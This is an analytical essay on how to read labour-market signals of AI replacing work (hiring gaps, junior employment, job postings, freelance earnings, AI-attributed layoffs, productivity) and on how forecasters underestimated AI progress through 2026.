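Hiring probably moves first, because leaving a post empty is cheaper and quieter than dismissing someone. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses labour-market data, and the group RAISE US. The study found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think firms mostly held back on hiring rather than laying people off.

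They also warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, because fewer than 4% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2023, when white-collar employment was already falling. AI can't have caused much of the early decline, though it could explain why the jobs have not come back.

Employment among younger workers is a sharper test of whether AI is replacing work, since AI can do much of what juniors do. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which estimated that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below its expected level. This gap is harder to explain by interest rates alone, unless rates hurt young people in those occupations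 more than other workers.

Job postings come out quickly and cover many industries, but employers can relabel a job without changing the number of jobs. The Burning Glass study found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. Suppose 20 of every 100 postings in an industry are entry-level, and employers rewrite one of them to ask for two years' experience. The entry-level share falls by 5%, within the study's range, though the number of jobs advertised hasn't changed. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC thinks something like this is happening. This is bad for graduates, but it doesn't mean that AI is doing the work.

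Freelance markets should react faster than payrolls because a client can stop buying at once. But average prices there can rise even as AI replaces work. In an invented market with 60 simple jobs at $50 and 40 difficult ones at $200, the average price is $110. If AI takes half of the simple jobs, the average price of the rest rises to about $136, although 30% of the jobs have gone and freelancers' total earnings have fallen by about 14%. Total earnings, the number of jobs, and the price of one fixed kind of job, such as translating 1,000 words, are therefore better signals.

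Layoffs attributed to AI get the most attention and are the hardest signal to interpret. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg explains that the count includes only cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, roughly twice the announced figure. Faisal notes that Goldman has not shown how it counts.

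Monthly counts of job cuts blamed on AI swing too much to measure what AI does. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October the number was 1,265, or 97% lower. AI did not become less able to replace people in those five months. More likely, a few large companies made announcements in the spring, or executives found by autumn that the economy was a better explanation to give. Companies now cite "market and economic conditions" more often than any other reason for the year's cuts.

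Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI before AI can do the work, as Andy Challenger of the same firm has suggested. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts that automation explains the layoffs, because evidence of productivity gains is still scarce. He cites a report by the analytics company ActivTrak that employees who use AI work 90 minutes longer a day than those who don't. Busy people may be more likely to use AI, so this is weak evidence that AI creates work.

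Errors in the opposite direction are likely in a recession. Goldman estimated in October that AI could displace one worker in 11, but found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make the layoffs that automation allows (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the cuts that AI made possible will come within a short period, and many firms will blame the economy for them.

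Output helps distinguish a recession from substitution by AI. In a recession firms lose sales and staff together, whereas substitution lets them keep up sales with fewer people. If AI is replacing work, output per hour should rise faster in the sectors that use it most. Soto and colleagues found in July that productivity had grown faster in sectors with high exposure to AI, but that the trends had been fairly steady over time. The difference in growth would be evidence of substitution if it had widened after AI arrived.

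Goldman finds that parts of the economy that use AI more have weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment, and the relationship is statistically significant. The job losses are mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Customer service has no famous adopter comparable to Scorsese, but it is full of routine exchanges that a firm can hand over to AI one at a time. The content of the work seems to predict job losses better than the fame of the first adopters.

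### Which way forecasters have erred

Most forecasts of AI over the past two years were too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they say "six months", readers should expect six to 18 months.

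| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
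| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast a pace between the old one and the new one. He also misread test scores near the bottom of the scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster can misread uptake in the same way, because a rise from 2% to 4% of an industry looks flat on an S-curve even though uptake has doubled.

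Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, though they were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Those forecasts extended only to the end of the year, whereas Todd's worst misses came from longer ones. This is also a reason to forecast uptake six months at a time and revise often.

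The record offers much less evidence about jobs. Forecasters underestimated AI's capability, revenue and use at work, yet most correctly predicted no large effects on the economy as a whole by now. The substitution arithmetic shows how both can be true. If AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks and half of those need no person, it replaces 2.9% of the work, and a 3% rise in output would offset that. Someone who had forecast the 5.7% perfectly could still have been badly wrong about the number of jobs by misjudging either the share of those tasks that need no person or the growth in output.

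*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement among experts than different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, also separates forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of its deployment and its effects on society. It cites a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

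A gap of 69 years between AI being able to do every job and actually doing it looks far too long after two years in which AI beat most forecasts. But some gap is likely, and its length will differ by industry. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider. For one profession, these events might include a fall in junior hiring while output keeps rising, or a drop in freelancers' total earnings for a fixed kind of work. A forecaster who had listed them before a famous colleague's announcement would find it easier not to overreact.
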